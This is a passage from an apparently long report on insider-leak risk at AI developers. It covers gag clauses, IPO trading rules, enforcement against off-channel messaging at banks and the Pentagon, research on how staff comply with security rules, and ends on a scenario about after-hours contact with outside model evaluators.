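Some rules have little to do with secrets. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had just left Google DeepMind, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed there in 2024. He said the clause "forbids any criticism forever". Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned from DeepMind's London office over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was in principle not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life.

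IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that dozens of staff then discussed the clause on an internal messaging system. An executive told them on 30 October that Google would not enforce it against people who leave. The company removed the lifelong part from contracts for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged. One employee doubted that a court would uphold the ban but thought it would frighten people anyway.

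The clause banning criticism is useless for keeping models secret. Liguori could criticise Google's military contracts using only what newspapers had already printed, and an admirer of the company could praise a secret model in detail without breaking the clause. A confidentiality agreement already forbids people to reveal secrets, whether in praise or in anger. Developers should keep bans on criticism out of their security rules if they want staff to believe those rules are about security.

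A share sale gives a company better reasons to control publicity. US securities law restricts how a company may promote its shares before selling them, and an employee's excited post about an upcoming model could look like promotion. After the sale, the same post could move the share price.

Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, dealt with part of this problem by restricting employees' trades. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in writing, and many must then wait 60 days, twice the legal minimum. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that this is meant to let executives talk to staff more openly. An employee who learns of a launch planned for next week can't rush to sell or hold back a sale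 in response. The approach is attractive because it restricts what people do with a secret and leaves them free to discuss it at work, but it can't stop an employee from telling a friend who trades.

Anthropic also tried to limit how many outsiders knew about its IPO. It told some of its 22 banks to put no more than four bankers on the deal, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). One person involved said the likely reason was fear of leaks, and the banks got around the limit. Even if all 22 banks had kept to the limit, up to 88 bankers would have known about the IPO, besides the lawyers. Reuters published many details of the draft filing weeks before Anthropic made it public.

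### Talk about pay and working conditions

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States, though not supervisors, the right to act together over pay and working conditions, which includes discussing them with each other and in public. A rule such as "never post about the company" would forbid much of that discussion, and an employer that enforced it could face a legal dispute.

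Those concerned with security reply that an employer can still protect its trade secrets if it specifies what they are. A narrower rule might forbid staff to reveal the design, abilities or launch date of an unreleased model, but state that they may still discuss pay, hours and safety at work.

Some posts combine confidential information with remarks about working conditions. If an engineer writes, "We have worked 80 hours a week since March to finish the speech model", the laboratory has a good reason to object to the words "speech model" but should be very careful about objecting to the rest. A rival's analyst would still infer from the 80 hours alone that a deadline is near. Under labour law, the laboratory has to accept that or reduce the hours.

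### Open scientific discussion

Researchers learn from colleagues at other companies and universities, and the public learns about AI partly from what researchers post. Rules that make people nervous can reduce both, even if the wording permits the conversation. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote in an open letter that their former colleagues had become afraid to disagree openly and to consult independent safety organisations, which OpenAI had previously encouraged. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* also reports the company's reply that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns, that "good-faith mistakes" do not cost people their jobs, and that heated debates about safety happen there every day.

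Both could be right, because a company can permit debate while its staff decide not to risk it after watching three colleagues lose their jobs. Threats have a similar effect. Hindustan Times reports that some technology leaders now avoid talking about AI in public so as not to attract attention.

Security staff would reply that one careless sentence can give away a training method, and that a researcher can still publish after a review. This is a fair answer if the review is quick. A developer could promise a decision within five working days and let the researcher publish if the deadline passes without one. It could also list what needs no review, such as work that is already public.

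Review works badly when the secret and the safety concern are the same fact. With the design technique behind OpenAI's Astra, for example, a reviewer could not have removed the secret without also removing the warning.

### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Training people to watch for foreign spies can lead them to suspect foreign colleagues. According to Babel, when OpenAI tightened its security in 2025, the Financial Times reported concern about growing xenophobia at US technology companies, which employ many people of Asian origin. Mint reports that several officials in the Trump administration call the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a national security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing.

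Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a rule based on nationality, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

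Nationality is also a poor way to find spies. Suppose half of the hypothetical laboratory's 3,000 staff are foreign-born, and it has three spies, two of them foreign-born. If the security team watches all 1,500 foreign-born employees, it will watch 1,498 innocent people and miss one spy. It would do better to watch the 60 people who can access the weights, wherever they were born.

Just Security recommends checking staff more thoroughly the more harm they could do with their access. Most would need only a basic check, while those who can move model weights would face detailed questions about money and foreign influence. For contacts abroad, it cites a US arms-export rule under which employers look for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with those countries' agents or citizens. Nationality alone does not bar someone under this rule.

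This test is better than a ban but less neutral than it sounds. An employer that applied it mechanically would flag nearly every immigrant with family abroad. For example, a researcher from China who phones her parents every Sunday and visits them each year both travels regularly and has continuing contact with Chinese citizens.

Under California law, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate an applicant must tell the applicant, get written permission and supply a copy of the report on request. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see such an assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. The applicant then couldn't find out if the government had confused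 her with someone of the same name, so an independent person would need to hear appeals.

For everyday contact, the laboratory can base its reporting rule on behavior rather than nationality. Staff would report anyone who presses them about unreleased work, offers money for information or keeps coming back after a refusal. The researcher wouldn't have to report her Sunday phone calls, but she would have to report a cousin who suddenly wanted to know when the next model was coming out. The same rule would apply to her American colleagues.

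## How banks and governments found staff using unapproved messaging

Locking phones away during a meeting does not stop employees from texting colleagues about it afterwards. AI developers publish little about how often their staff do this. But banks and governments have restricted work messages on private apps for years, and investigators have examined what people sent. They found unapproved messaging at every level, from interns at a bank to the US Secretary of Defense.

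### Why banks have to keep messages

US law requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to preserve their business communications. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *16 “At One Blow”* (2022), traces the duty to section 17(a)(1) of the Securities Exchange Act and to Rule 17a-4(b)(4), which regulators made under it. Regulators read a trader's messages if they suspect the trader cheated a customer. A bank can't reliably archive texts on a phone it doesn't administer, so banks told staff to do business only on approved channels.

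A bank breaks the law when it fails to keep a record of a business message, whatever the message contains. If two bankers discuss a bond sale on WhatsApp and the bank keeps no record, it is in breach even if the sale is honest and no outsider reads the messages. The bank cases are therefore good evidence that people ignore messaging bans, but they give little indication of how much confidential information leaks as a result.

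### What US regulators found

In December 2021 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, fined JPMorgan's securities arm $125 million. The firm admitted to what the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021) called "widespread and longstanding failures" to preserve written messages. The derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2021), ordered JPMorgan to pay another $75 million the same day.

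From at least January 2018 to November 2020, JPMorgan staff used WhatsApp, private email and personal phones for business communication with each other and with people outside the bank. The Hill's *SEC issues $125M fine to JPMorgan* reports that supervisors and managers were among them. The SEC's order, quoted in NYU Law's enforcement database, describes the practice among employees "throughout the firm, including those at senior levels".

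By then the SEC had begun a wider inquiry. The banks' archives didn't contain messages sent on unapproved apps, so the firms gathered messages from the personal devices of a sample of their staff. The sample included senior and junior investment bankers and traders, according to Funds Society's *SEC Charges 16 Wall Street Firms with Widespread Recordkeeping Failures*. In September 2022, the SEC (2022) announced that 15 broker-dealers and an affiliated investment adviser had admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion. The CFTC imposed more than $710 million in additional fines the same day, according to Reed Smith's *SEC and CFTC Charge Several Firms with Recordkeeping Failures*.

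The table covers the SEC's penalties only. The averages are approximate.

| Date | Firms | SEC penalties | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 1 | $125 million | $125 million |
| September 2022 | 16 | more than $1.1 billion | about $69 million |
| Fiscal year 2024 | more than 70 | more than $600 million | about $9 million |
| January 2025 | 12 | $63.1 million | about $5 million |

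The SEC charged more than 100 firms and collected more than $2 billion from December 2021 to the end of fiscal year 2024, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The average penalty fell steeply over those years. Staff may have behaved better, but the SEC also moved from the largest Wall Street firms to smaller ones, so the lower average doesn't show whether behavior improved.

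The January 2025 group included Blackstone, Charles Schwab and Kohlberg Kravis Roberts. Each of the 12 firms had failed to supervise its staff properly, and the people who broke the rule again included supervisors and senior managers, according to the SEC's *Twelve Firms to Pay More Than $63 Million Combined* (2025). The managers' involvement should worry an AI developer most. A junior banker whose manager texts her about a deal can hardly report the text to that same manager, and she would have to correct her boss to move the conversation to the approved channel.

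One firm in the group, PJT Partners, reported itself and paid $600,000. The next smallest penalty was $4 million. The SEC said it had reduced PJT's penalty because the firm reported itself, but the firms differ in size, so the gap doesn't show exactly how large the reduction was.

The SEC announced these settlements a week before a new president took office, and the law firm White & Case titled its note on them *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions*. As with arrests for leaking, fewer cases wouldn't show that bankers had stopped texting, because the number of cases depends on how many phones the regulator asks to see.

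Settlements also come long after the messages were sent. The September 2022 cases covered messages from January 2018 to September 2021, before most of the firms had seen a rival pay a large fine, so these cases can't show whether the fines worked.

### The British review

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms to record and monitor messages about regulated business, and to take reasonable steps to keep staff off unrecorded channels. The FCA has so far preferred talking to firms over fining them on a large scale, according to Macfarlanes' *Off-channel communications in financial services*.

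The Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025) surveyed 11 wholesale banks, which serve companies and investors rather than households. All 11 had improved their controls over the previous two years. Three reported no breaches of their own messaging policies in the preceding 12 months. The other eight reported 178, and three of those eight accounted for 131.

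The three banks with the most breaches may have had more staff breaking the rules, or they may have been better at catching them. The FCA warned that a low number doesn't show that a bank's controls work. It relied on what the banks told it and, unlike the American investigators, didn't have personal phones searched, so the 178 breaches are only the ones that banks caught and recorded. Some were probably trivial, because a bank's own policy can forbid messages that the FCA's rules allow, such as a text to arrange a meeting. The banks also counted one incident involving a group of interns as a single breach.

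People at director grade or above were involved in 41% of the breaches. Whether that is disproportionate depends on what share of bank staff hold those grades. If a fifth did, they would have broken the rule almost three times as often as everyone else. If two-fifths did, the rates would be nearly equal. Directors also spend more time with clients and may be monitored more closely, either of which could raise their share. Still, the figure shows that off-channel messaging is not mainly a habit of careless junior staff.

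The banks listed severe punishments, including smaller bonuses, delayed promotion and dismissal. The FCA found no evidence that any bank had used the harshest of these. A director who knows this will probably worry less about breaking the policy than one who has only read it.

Two of the 11 banks looked for staff who used the approved apps much less than colleagues in similar jobs. This comparison can reveal someone who has moved to another channel, and it doesn't require the bank to read any private messages. However, someone who prefers the telephone would look the same.

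### Signal at the Pentagon

On 15 March 2025, US forces attacked the Houthis in Yemen. Between two and four hours before the strikes, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth sent launch times, strike times and aircraft types to a Signal group from his personal phone. The group's 19 members included the editor of The Atlantic magazine, whom the National Security Advisor had added by mistake.

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), the internal watchdog of the US Department of Defense, compared the message with an email that the commander of the operation had sent the evening before. The email was marked secret, and some of its details matched those in the message. Hegseth stated that he had sent only general details that either weren't classified or that he could safely declassify. The inspectors accepted that he had the authority to decide this, but found that he had broken a departmental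 rule against using a personal phone for official business and an unapproved app for nonpublic information.

Hegseth spent the day in a temporary secure room at his home, where he had several approved, secure ways to reach the other officials. Even when an employer provides good tools, it can't count on staff to use them.

The department's phone ban had a similar limit. Nobody could bring a mobile phone into Hegseth's office suite at the Pentagon. At his request, his communications staff ran a cable from his personal phone, which stayed outside, to a screen, keyboard and mouse in the office, which let him read and write messages at his desk. He said he wanted to receive non-official messages more easily and that the arrangement followed the security rules. Officials removed it by late April 2025, and the inspectors could not determine whether it had followed the rules. An AI developer with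 phone lockers should have a rule that covers access to phones through other devices, as well as the phones themselves.

Five officials told the inspectors about other Signal groups in which Hegseth allegedly discussed the department's business. Much of what they described was mundane, such as arranging meetings, dealing with questions from the media or telling one another to check their official email. But one official said Hegseth had also posted the attack plans in a group that included people from outside the department. The inspectors couldn't check this because Hegseth would not let them examine his phone.

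Members of the original group had set its messages to delete themselves, at first after a week. By the time the department took screenshots on 27 March, the message with the attack times was gone. The White House held a fuller version, but the department declined to share it. The inspectors' best record was therefore the copy published by The Atlantic, whose editor had been added to the group by mistake.

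### Why Pentagon staff used unapproved apps

The inspectors saw Hegseth's messages as part of a department-wide problem. In a companion report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), they reviewed seven of their reports from 2021 to 2024. The unredacted parts of the review give reasons for the problem that vary considerably between offices.

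Some people thought the apps were secure, and one of the OpenAI researchers dismissed in October 2026 defended disappearing messages on similar grounds. The department's instruction forbids staff to use outside messaging services for nonpublic information, regardless of the services' "perceived appearance of security". Signal's encryption is strong, but it can't protect a conversation from someone a member has invited into it.

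Other staff lacked suitable equipment. When the department's staff began working from home during the pandemic in 2020, some offices were not ready, and people reported using unauthorised video apps and their own laptops, printers and phones. An air force team in Romania that handled deliveries of military equipment to Ukraine sent official information over public networks from personal devices. Its commanders had not given it suitable communications equipment or told it clearly which information was classified.

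The department's own tools didn't meet all the needs of military commands that worked with foreign partners, and some partners lacked the technology or computer skills to use them. In 2025 the department's technology office acknowledged that these commands still could not fully and securely share unclassified messages with allies.

The director of the Defense Digital Service, a technology team within the US Department of Defense, regularly used an unauthorised messaging app for official business and condoned its use by his staff. Four of his 11 subordinates said there was a perception that people used the app to avoid public records laws, and five said there was a perception that people discussed classified or sensitive matters on it. These perceptions don't prove that people used the app in either way.

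Staff who wanted permission to use an outside app could not easily tell whom to ask. An October 2023 memorandum gave the final decision to the department's chief information security officer, but the main instruction, reissued in March 2025, left that process out and still suggested that heads of individual offices could approve exceptions. The technology office agreed that this was confusing and promised to fix it.

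Reminders alone had little visible effect. Senior leaders sent several memorandums on information security between 2016 and 2023, yet the inspectors kept finding violations. Of the 48 recommendations in their seven reports, 22 were still open in September 2025. After the inspectors criticised a command that supports Ukraine, however, it wrote local procedures that told its personnel which systems to use and barred them from outside messaging services. A follow-up in October 2024 found its information security had improved, although the public version gives no count of messages before and after.

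The department doesn't know how widespread the practice is. The inspectors recommended a department-wide study, but the office responsible for security said it could not do one, partly because of limits on its authority and privacy concerns. It offered to add two questions to a survey planned for 2027, asking whether managers knew of such use and whether they had acted on it. The inspectors objected that this was too late and would reveal too little. The survey would also question some of the senior people who had been using the apps.

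### Clinton's email, British ministers and Samsung's chatbots

Hillary Clinton, as US Secretary of State from 2009 to 2013, used a private email account on a server at her home for her official correspondence. The State Department's inspector general reported in 2016 that she had never asked for approval, and that the officials responsible for security would not have given it. Two technical staff members raised concerns in 2010, and their superior told them never to speak of the matter again. The people who should have enforced the rule at the banks also had reasons not to enforce it.

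Clinton relied on a BlackBerry, an early smartphone, but could not take it into her office suite because it was a secure area. Early in 2009 her department asked the National Security Agency for a secure version like President Obama's, and the agency declined. That refusal may have helped keep her on her private account, but it cannot be why the account was set up, because its internet domain was registered that January, before the agency declined.

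British ministers used private channels under much looser rules. In July 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, reported on how ministers and officials at the health department used WhatsApp and private email during the pandemic. It found that messaging had grown rapidly without clear controls, and warned that important records of government decisions could be lost or handled insecurely.

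Samsung Electronics faced a similar problem with chatbots. In spring 2023, after engineers had pasted internal source code into ChatGPT, the company banned such tools on its computers, tablets and phones and on its internal networks. It asked people who used chatbots on their own devices not to enter company information, but it couldn't block them there. An engineer could obey the ban on company machines and still give ChatGPT the code by photographing the screen or retyping the code at home.

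In November 2023 Samsung announced its own model, Gauss, which its employees could use for tasks such as writing code. This removed one reason to use outside chatbots, but engineers who thought those chatbots gave better answers would still have a reason to use them.

### Whether the bans caused the messages

These cases show that many people, including senior staff, use private channels even when a rule forbids it, but not that they do so because of the rule.

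None of the official findings compares staff messaging before and after a ban, so they can't show whether a ban partly worked or made matters worse. For example, one bank's ban might cut work messages on private apps from 1,000 a day to 400, while a second bank's decision to close a popular chat tool might raise them from 100 a day to 400. Investigators who sampled phones three years later would find the same thing at both banks. They would rightly call the problem widespread, even though the first bank's ban had prevented more than half of the messages.

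Several details suggest other causes matter more. British ministers and officials started using WhatsApp even though no strict ban had pushed them to it. The Pentagon staff who improvised during the pandemic had much the same messaging rules as before, but were now working from homes without the right equipment. Bankers could text friends on their phones long before regulators looked into their messaging, and clients who text them expect a text back. In all these cases, people brought an existing habit to work.

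Some evidence does suggest that restrictions can lead people to find workarounds. Hegseth would not have needed a cable if he could have carried his phone into his office, so that restriction clearly prompted one. Samsung's ban gave its engineers a reason to use their own devices. These examples make displacement plausible in particular circumstances, but they can't show how common it is.

The sample also underrepresents offices whose staff kept to the approved tools, because inspectors went where somebody had complained or something had gone wrong. The SEC's phone samples are less skewed because they covered ordinary traders and bankers. But the announcements don't include the share of sampled staff who broke the rule or how the firms chose the sample. The SEC's word in 2022, "pervasive", could mean half the staff or nearly all of them.

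In most of the messages, people arranged meetings, chased replies or discussed deals with others who already knew about them, so these were also not leaks. Clinton's emails are one of the few cases with a count. The FBI reviewed about 30,000 that she had handed over, and the agencies concerned judged that 110 of them, about one in 270, had contained classified information when sent or received. Even those 110 went between officials and their contacts. The FBI found no direct evidence that anyone had broken into the account, though it thought a break-in possible.

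Private messaging can pose a serious risk even if few of the messages are sensitive. Most of the messages in Hegseth's group would have been no use to an enemy, but one, in the inspectors' view, could have led to a failed mission or harm to US pilots. If a ban on private messaging is worthwhile, it is because of occasional messages like that one.

### What carries over to an AI developer

Unlike a bank, an AI developer has no general duty to keep every business message for a regulator. It is concerned with keeping secrets from outsiders. If two researchers cleared for the same information discuss a training method on Signal, they break the company's policy and leave no record, but they haven't leaked anything.

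A message that staff send on an unapproved app may even be safer than one on the approved channel, because the intruders who reached Slack messages at OpenAI and Anthropic would not have found a Signal conversation. Banks can treat a fuller archive as having almost no downside, but an AI developer that records more also creates a larger store of secrets that could be stolen. It should keep this archive separate from its everyday chat system and let very few people open it.

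Unapproved messaging still carries considerable risks. An employee can add anyone with a phone number to a Signal group, including the wrong person, as the National Security Advisor did, whereas a company can limit an approved tool to the people on a compartment's list. Spyware on a personal phone can read messages after the app has decrypted them. If a secret does get out, investigators can't use automatically deleted messages to find the source or clear an innocent person.

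The findings about senior staff apply well to AI developers. At the banks, the Pentagon and the State Department, people with authority used the forbidden channels, and their subordinates knew. Executives at an AI developer usually know the launch dates, the deals and the results of the latest training run, so their messages are more useful to a rival than most engineers' messages. Other staff are also unlikely to keep following a messaging policy if the chief executive runs the company from a private chat group. A developer that audits messaging should therefore start with its executives.

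Like the military commands, AI researchers talk to people who cannot log in to their employer's internal chat, including collaborators at universities, testers at outside organisations and friends at other laboratories. A developer that approves only internal tools should expect staff to message these people off-channel, even if its policy forbids it.

A regulator can fine a bank or restrict its business if the bank refuses to gather messages from its bankers' phones. An AI developer has no such power over its researchers, and in many places privacy law limits what it may demand to see. It will therefore know less about its staff's habits than the SEC learned about bankers' habits, and perhaps no more than the Pentagon knows about its own staff's.

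A rough estimate for the hypothetical laboratory of 3,000 people suggests how many leaks such rules might prevent. Suppose 44 of the 440 people in its middle tier each send ten work messages a day on private apps. Over 250 working days, they would send 110,000 messages. If sensitive messages are as rare as classified ones were in Clinton's email, about 400 of those would contain something a rival wanted. If one in 100 of these sensitive messages went to the wrong person, the laboratory would have about four leaks a year.

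All these inputs are guesses except Clinton's ratio, which comes from a diplomat and may be far too low for researchers who talk mostly about the model. But unless the guesses are very wrong, the great majority of the 110,000 messages do no harm. The laboratory would do better to make sure outsiders can't join a project's conversation than to spend the year searching for mostly harmless messages.

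## Why restrictions push people to other channels, and what reduces it

The investigators who read bankers' messages learned that staff broke the rules, but had little need to find out why. Security researchers have asked employees in ordinary offices, and they offer two main explanations. Following a rule can take more time and effort than people are willing to spend, and people who feel watched or unfairly treated may stop caring about the rules. None of the studies below took place at an AI developer or counted leaks, so they explain behaviour better than they predict how many secrets a rule will protect.

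### The cost of obeying

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed a rule's drawbacks and benefits for themselves, as well as those they thought it had for the company. The researchers compared employees' patience to a budget. Each rule uses up some of it, and when it runs out, people stop complying. Sasse writes in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that the effort people feel they are making matters more than the effort an outsider would measure, and that it adds up across all their security tasks.

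Suppose a researcher at the hypothetical laboratory of 3,000 people will tolerate 15 minutes of security a day. Phone lockers take four minutes, logins five and approvals for sending files another four. The laboratory then adds a messaging rule that takes five minutes, putting her three minutes over. A guard watches the lockers and her computer requires the logins, so she will probably ignore the messaging rule. The laboratory might get her to follow the rule as written by making the logins quicker.

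Seventeen interviews can suggest an idea like this but can't show how common the behaviour is. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) used 126 interviews at a large energy company and a survey with 1,256 respondents. In one survey scenario, a group has a deadline, but some members can't open the files they need, and getting them permission takes about a week. The most popular response, which 32.6% chose, was to email the restricted files to everyone on the group's mailing list. The people who chose it rated it the second riskiest option. In their comments, most respondents described missing the deadline as a certain and serious harm, and a security breach as something that might never happen.

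All four responses offered in the survey were against policy, so it can't show how many people would have waited the week. Random answers would have given each response 25%. The result still shows people choosing a method they know to be dangerous, so more training about the danger would probably not have changed their minds.

Half the employees told the interviewers that they had shared passwords so that colleagues could get into a system quickly. *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) later analysed 118 interviews, apparently from the same company, in more detail. Only 13 of those people described staff using a colleague's account because their own took too long to set up. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they differ enough that neither should be taken as precise. Because the interviews apparently come from the same company, the two papers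 count as one study. The same research group had also interviewed 86 people at a telecommunications company.

"Shadow security" is the later paper's term for the protective measures that staff invent when they think the official ones are unworkable. The table shows the obstacles that staff described, and one person could mention several.

| Obstacle | People who mentioned it | Example of what staff did instead |
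|---|---|---|
| Security measures blocked a task | 53 | 43 people used methods the company had not prescribed |
| Following the rule slowed the work | 47 | Moved files on an unencrypted memory stick, then deleted them |
| IT support was slow | 38 | Used a colleague's account |
| There were too many passwords | 37 | Wrote them down and tried to keep the paper safe |
| Information was not available when needed | 28 | Let a colleague into their email during an absence |

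All 118 interviewees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. They had volunteered in response to a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. Even so, their answers suggest that people don't break security rules mainly out of ignorance or indifference. One interviewee described a new colleague who used other people's logins for about four months and got his own access only when he was about to leave. Eight interviewees thought the company ignored the problems they reported, including one who had pointed out that a contractor's laptop still held a director's files.

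People did follow rules that took almost no extra effort. Nineteen interviewees mentioned security measures that were part of something they had to do anyway. In a new wing where nobody had a fixed desk, for example, staff had to clear their papers away every evening. Colleagues helped too. One man turned people's screens upside down if they left their computers unlocked, and they learned to lock them.

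Kirlappos and colleagues accept that a technical block can prevent workarounds, although it annoys people. A block works only if it covers every convenient route, which Samsung's ban on chatbots could not do.

Some people respond to a burdensome rule by obeying it and doing less. The long-term effects Sasse lists include staff who stop answering email from home, stop working with outside organisations or leave the company. A laboratory could therefore record no breaches of its messaging rule because its researchers had stopped talking to outside evaluators.

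### Resentment

Monitoring may help explain why some people deliberately harm an employer, which slow tools don't explain. *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) argues that monitoring can make people feel less responsible for their own conduct. The researchers summarise the work in Harvard Business Review's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022). They first surveyed more than 100 employees and found more rule-breaking among those who were monitored, though employers may simply monitor the people who already misbehave. They then gave tasks to 200 people, and the half who were told they would be under surveillance were more likely to cheat.

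On this account, people who feel watched leave it to the watcher to decide what is acceptable, and then do things they would otherwise think wrong. The effect was weaker among those who felt their employer treated them fairly. But the effect is probably a different size for leaks, because an AI researcher who leaks may lose their career, while someone who cheats on an experimenter's task risks little.

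Posey, Bennett and colleagues (2011), in *When computer monitoring backfires*, surveyed 439 people in banking, finance and insurance. Monitoring was associated with more computer abuse inside the company, but not with more antisocial behaviour in general. People who thought the monitoring invaded their privacy were more likely to consider the company's procedures unfair, which made them more likely to think that what they received from it was unfair. Both perceptions of unfairness were associated with more computer abuse. As in the first of Thiel's studies, some companies may have monitored more because they already had more abuse.

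*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and intruded less. Monitoring did not improve performance when employers gave no explicit purpose for it. These findings are only indirect evidence about leaks, but the one about intrusion is consistent with Posey's survey.

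### When punishment works

Monitoring can also deter people, and Thiel and colleagues accept that it prevents some theft. Willison, Warkentin and Johnston (2016) studied deterrence and resentment together by giving employees written scenarios and asking what they would do. Some who saw the company's procedures as unfair intended to misuse its computers, and the strength of this effect depended partly on how certain punishment seemed. The study measured intentions because the researchers couldn't observe real misuse.

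Punishment rarely seems certain in practice. Kirlappos and colleagues (2013) describe a company, studied earlier by one of them, that publicly threatened to dismiss anyone who broke its main security rules. They write that it would have had to dismiss half its workforce every month to carry out the threat. British banks also seem to seldom use their harshest penalties for unapproved messaging.

A rough calculation suggests that a threat of dismissal is more likely to work when the approved tool is fast. Suppose a researcher's time is worth $200 an hour, the approved tool would delay her question by an hour, and dismissal would cost her $500,000. If she uses her own phone, she avoids the delay but has a one in 10,000 chance of being caught and dismissed. The expected penalty is $50, so she comes out $150 ahead by breaking the rule. Doubling the cost of dismissal would still leave her $100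 ahead. If the company instead cut the delay to ten minutes, breaking the rule would save her only about $33 of her time, which is less than the $50 expected penalty.

By contrast, if she uploads a project file to a personal account from a managed laptop, the chance of getting caught might be one in ten. The expected penalty would then be $50,000, which is more than almost any convenience is worth. These figures are invented, and people don't work out such sums before sending a message, but they do notice whether colleagues get caught.

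Deterrence should therefore matter most for deliberate acts that leave a record, such as copying files in bulk from company machines. For ordinary messages on private phones, the effort of obeying should matter more, because the employer rarely sees the breach and the sender usually means well. Resentment becomes the larger danger when monitoring reaches into private life or when managers escape penalties that junior staff receive. Convenient tools won't dissuade a spy who took the job to steal, and who has already accepted the risk of punishment.

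Punishment can also scare staff away from conversations that the rules permit. The dismissed OpenAI researchers said this had happened at OpenAI. An employer that punishes someone to deter others should therefore say exactly which act it punished.

### Treating staff well

In a 2016 technical report, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argue that employers should rely less on threatening staff. A related paper, *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*, lists three things that bring an employee's interests closer to the employer's: interest in the job, a feeling that the organisation supports its staff, and ties to co-workers.

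The second of these is the easiest for an employer to change. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* recommends flexible work, help for employees in difficulty, fair pay and constructive supervision. These should reduce disgruntlement, a common motive for sabotage, theft and espionage. Moore (2018), in *Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat*, adds that if an organisation catches an insider but doesn't fix the bad management that provoked them, the same thing may happen again.

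It is plausible that treating staff well reduces leaks, but the evidence is thin. The paper on modelling is based on three incidents and an exploratory survey of organisations. Good treatment also doesn't stop a contented engineer from texting a colleague because it's quicker. Ties to co-workers may even encourage that kind of breach. The people at the energy company who lent out their passwords did it to help colleagues, and expected the same favour in return. An AI developer should treat its staff well for other reasons too, and any reduction in leaks is an added benefit.

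### Writing rules that people will follow

The approved tool should be about as quick as the one it replaces, which the laboratory can check by timing both. If a researcher can start a Signal conversation with an outsider in one minute, but the approved tool requires a form and a two-day wait, people will use Signal. The laboratory should run the test at night and from a train, since the approved tool may work well only at a desk.

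No tool will suit every case, so staff need a quick way to ask for an exception. A duty officer who can decide within 15 minutes is more useful than a committee that meets weekly. The officer can refuse, as long as they offer another way to get the work done. The laboratory can also learn from these requests what its tools can't do. If 30 people ask to send large files to the same university, the laboratory should set up an approved route to that university instead of granting 30 exceptions.

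Executives have to follow the same rules, partly because staff learn the rules from their managers. At the energy company, 57 of the 118 interviewees had picked up security messages by talking with a manager or colleagues, yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. A chief executive who moves a conversation back to the approved tool in front of staff will probably teach them more than an annual course. The laboratory should also let the duty officer refuse an executive's request, and the board should review any case in which someone overrules the officer.

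Giving reasons for a rule helps less than one might hope. In a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton, described in Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, the most common justifications for high levels of monitoring did not make companies seem more ethical. Reasons are still worth giving when they help people apply the rule. For example, "for security" is too vague to help an engineer choose between a group chat and a call to one colleague she knows well. She can see why the chat is riskier if she is told that a private group has no list of approved members and that someone may add the wrong person.

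The laboratory should monitor project files, managed devices and approved channels, and leave private phones, home life and personal accounts alone unless it has grounds to suspect a particular person. It should tell staff in advance what it records, who can read the records and when it deletes them. Kirlappos and Sasse argue in *What Usable Security Really Means* (2014) that employers neglect the value of trusting employees to do the right thing. The laboratory can't rely on trust alone to protect model weights, but it can limit its closest monitoring to the systems that hold them. With these limits, it will miss some leaks that a search of everyone's phones would have found, but fewer people would have a grievance. It might also attract more applicants, since Ethical Systems reports that heavy monitoring can put candidates off.

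### A question from an evaluator at night

A team of 12 at the hypothetical laboratory works with an outside organisation that tests the unreleased model for dangerous abilities. At 11 p.m., a tester in another time zone finds that the model has stopped answering. She needs to know whether this is a fault or a safeguard, and she will lose a day of testing if nobody replies before morning. The team gets about 200 such questions a year.

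The laboratory could forbid staff from messaging outsiders after hours. It could give named testers guest accounts on a tool that records messages. Or it could let staff use private apps as long as they never mention the model's design, abilities or launch date.

Suppose that under the ban, half of the 200 questions wait about nine hours and the team answers the other half on private phones. Because these conversations officially don't happen, nobody has told the team what to leave out, and 30% of the private answers contain something that shouldn't be on a private phone. With the recorded tool, the team answers 180 questions there and 20 privately, and the share of private answers with such material is still 30%. If the laboratory permits private messaging, the team answers all 200 questions privately, but the rule on content reduces that share to 10%.

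| | Ban | Recorded tool with guests | Private apps with a rule on content |
|---|---|---|---|
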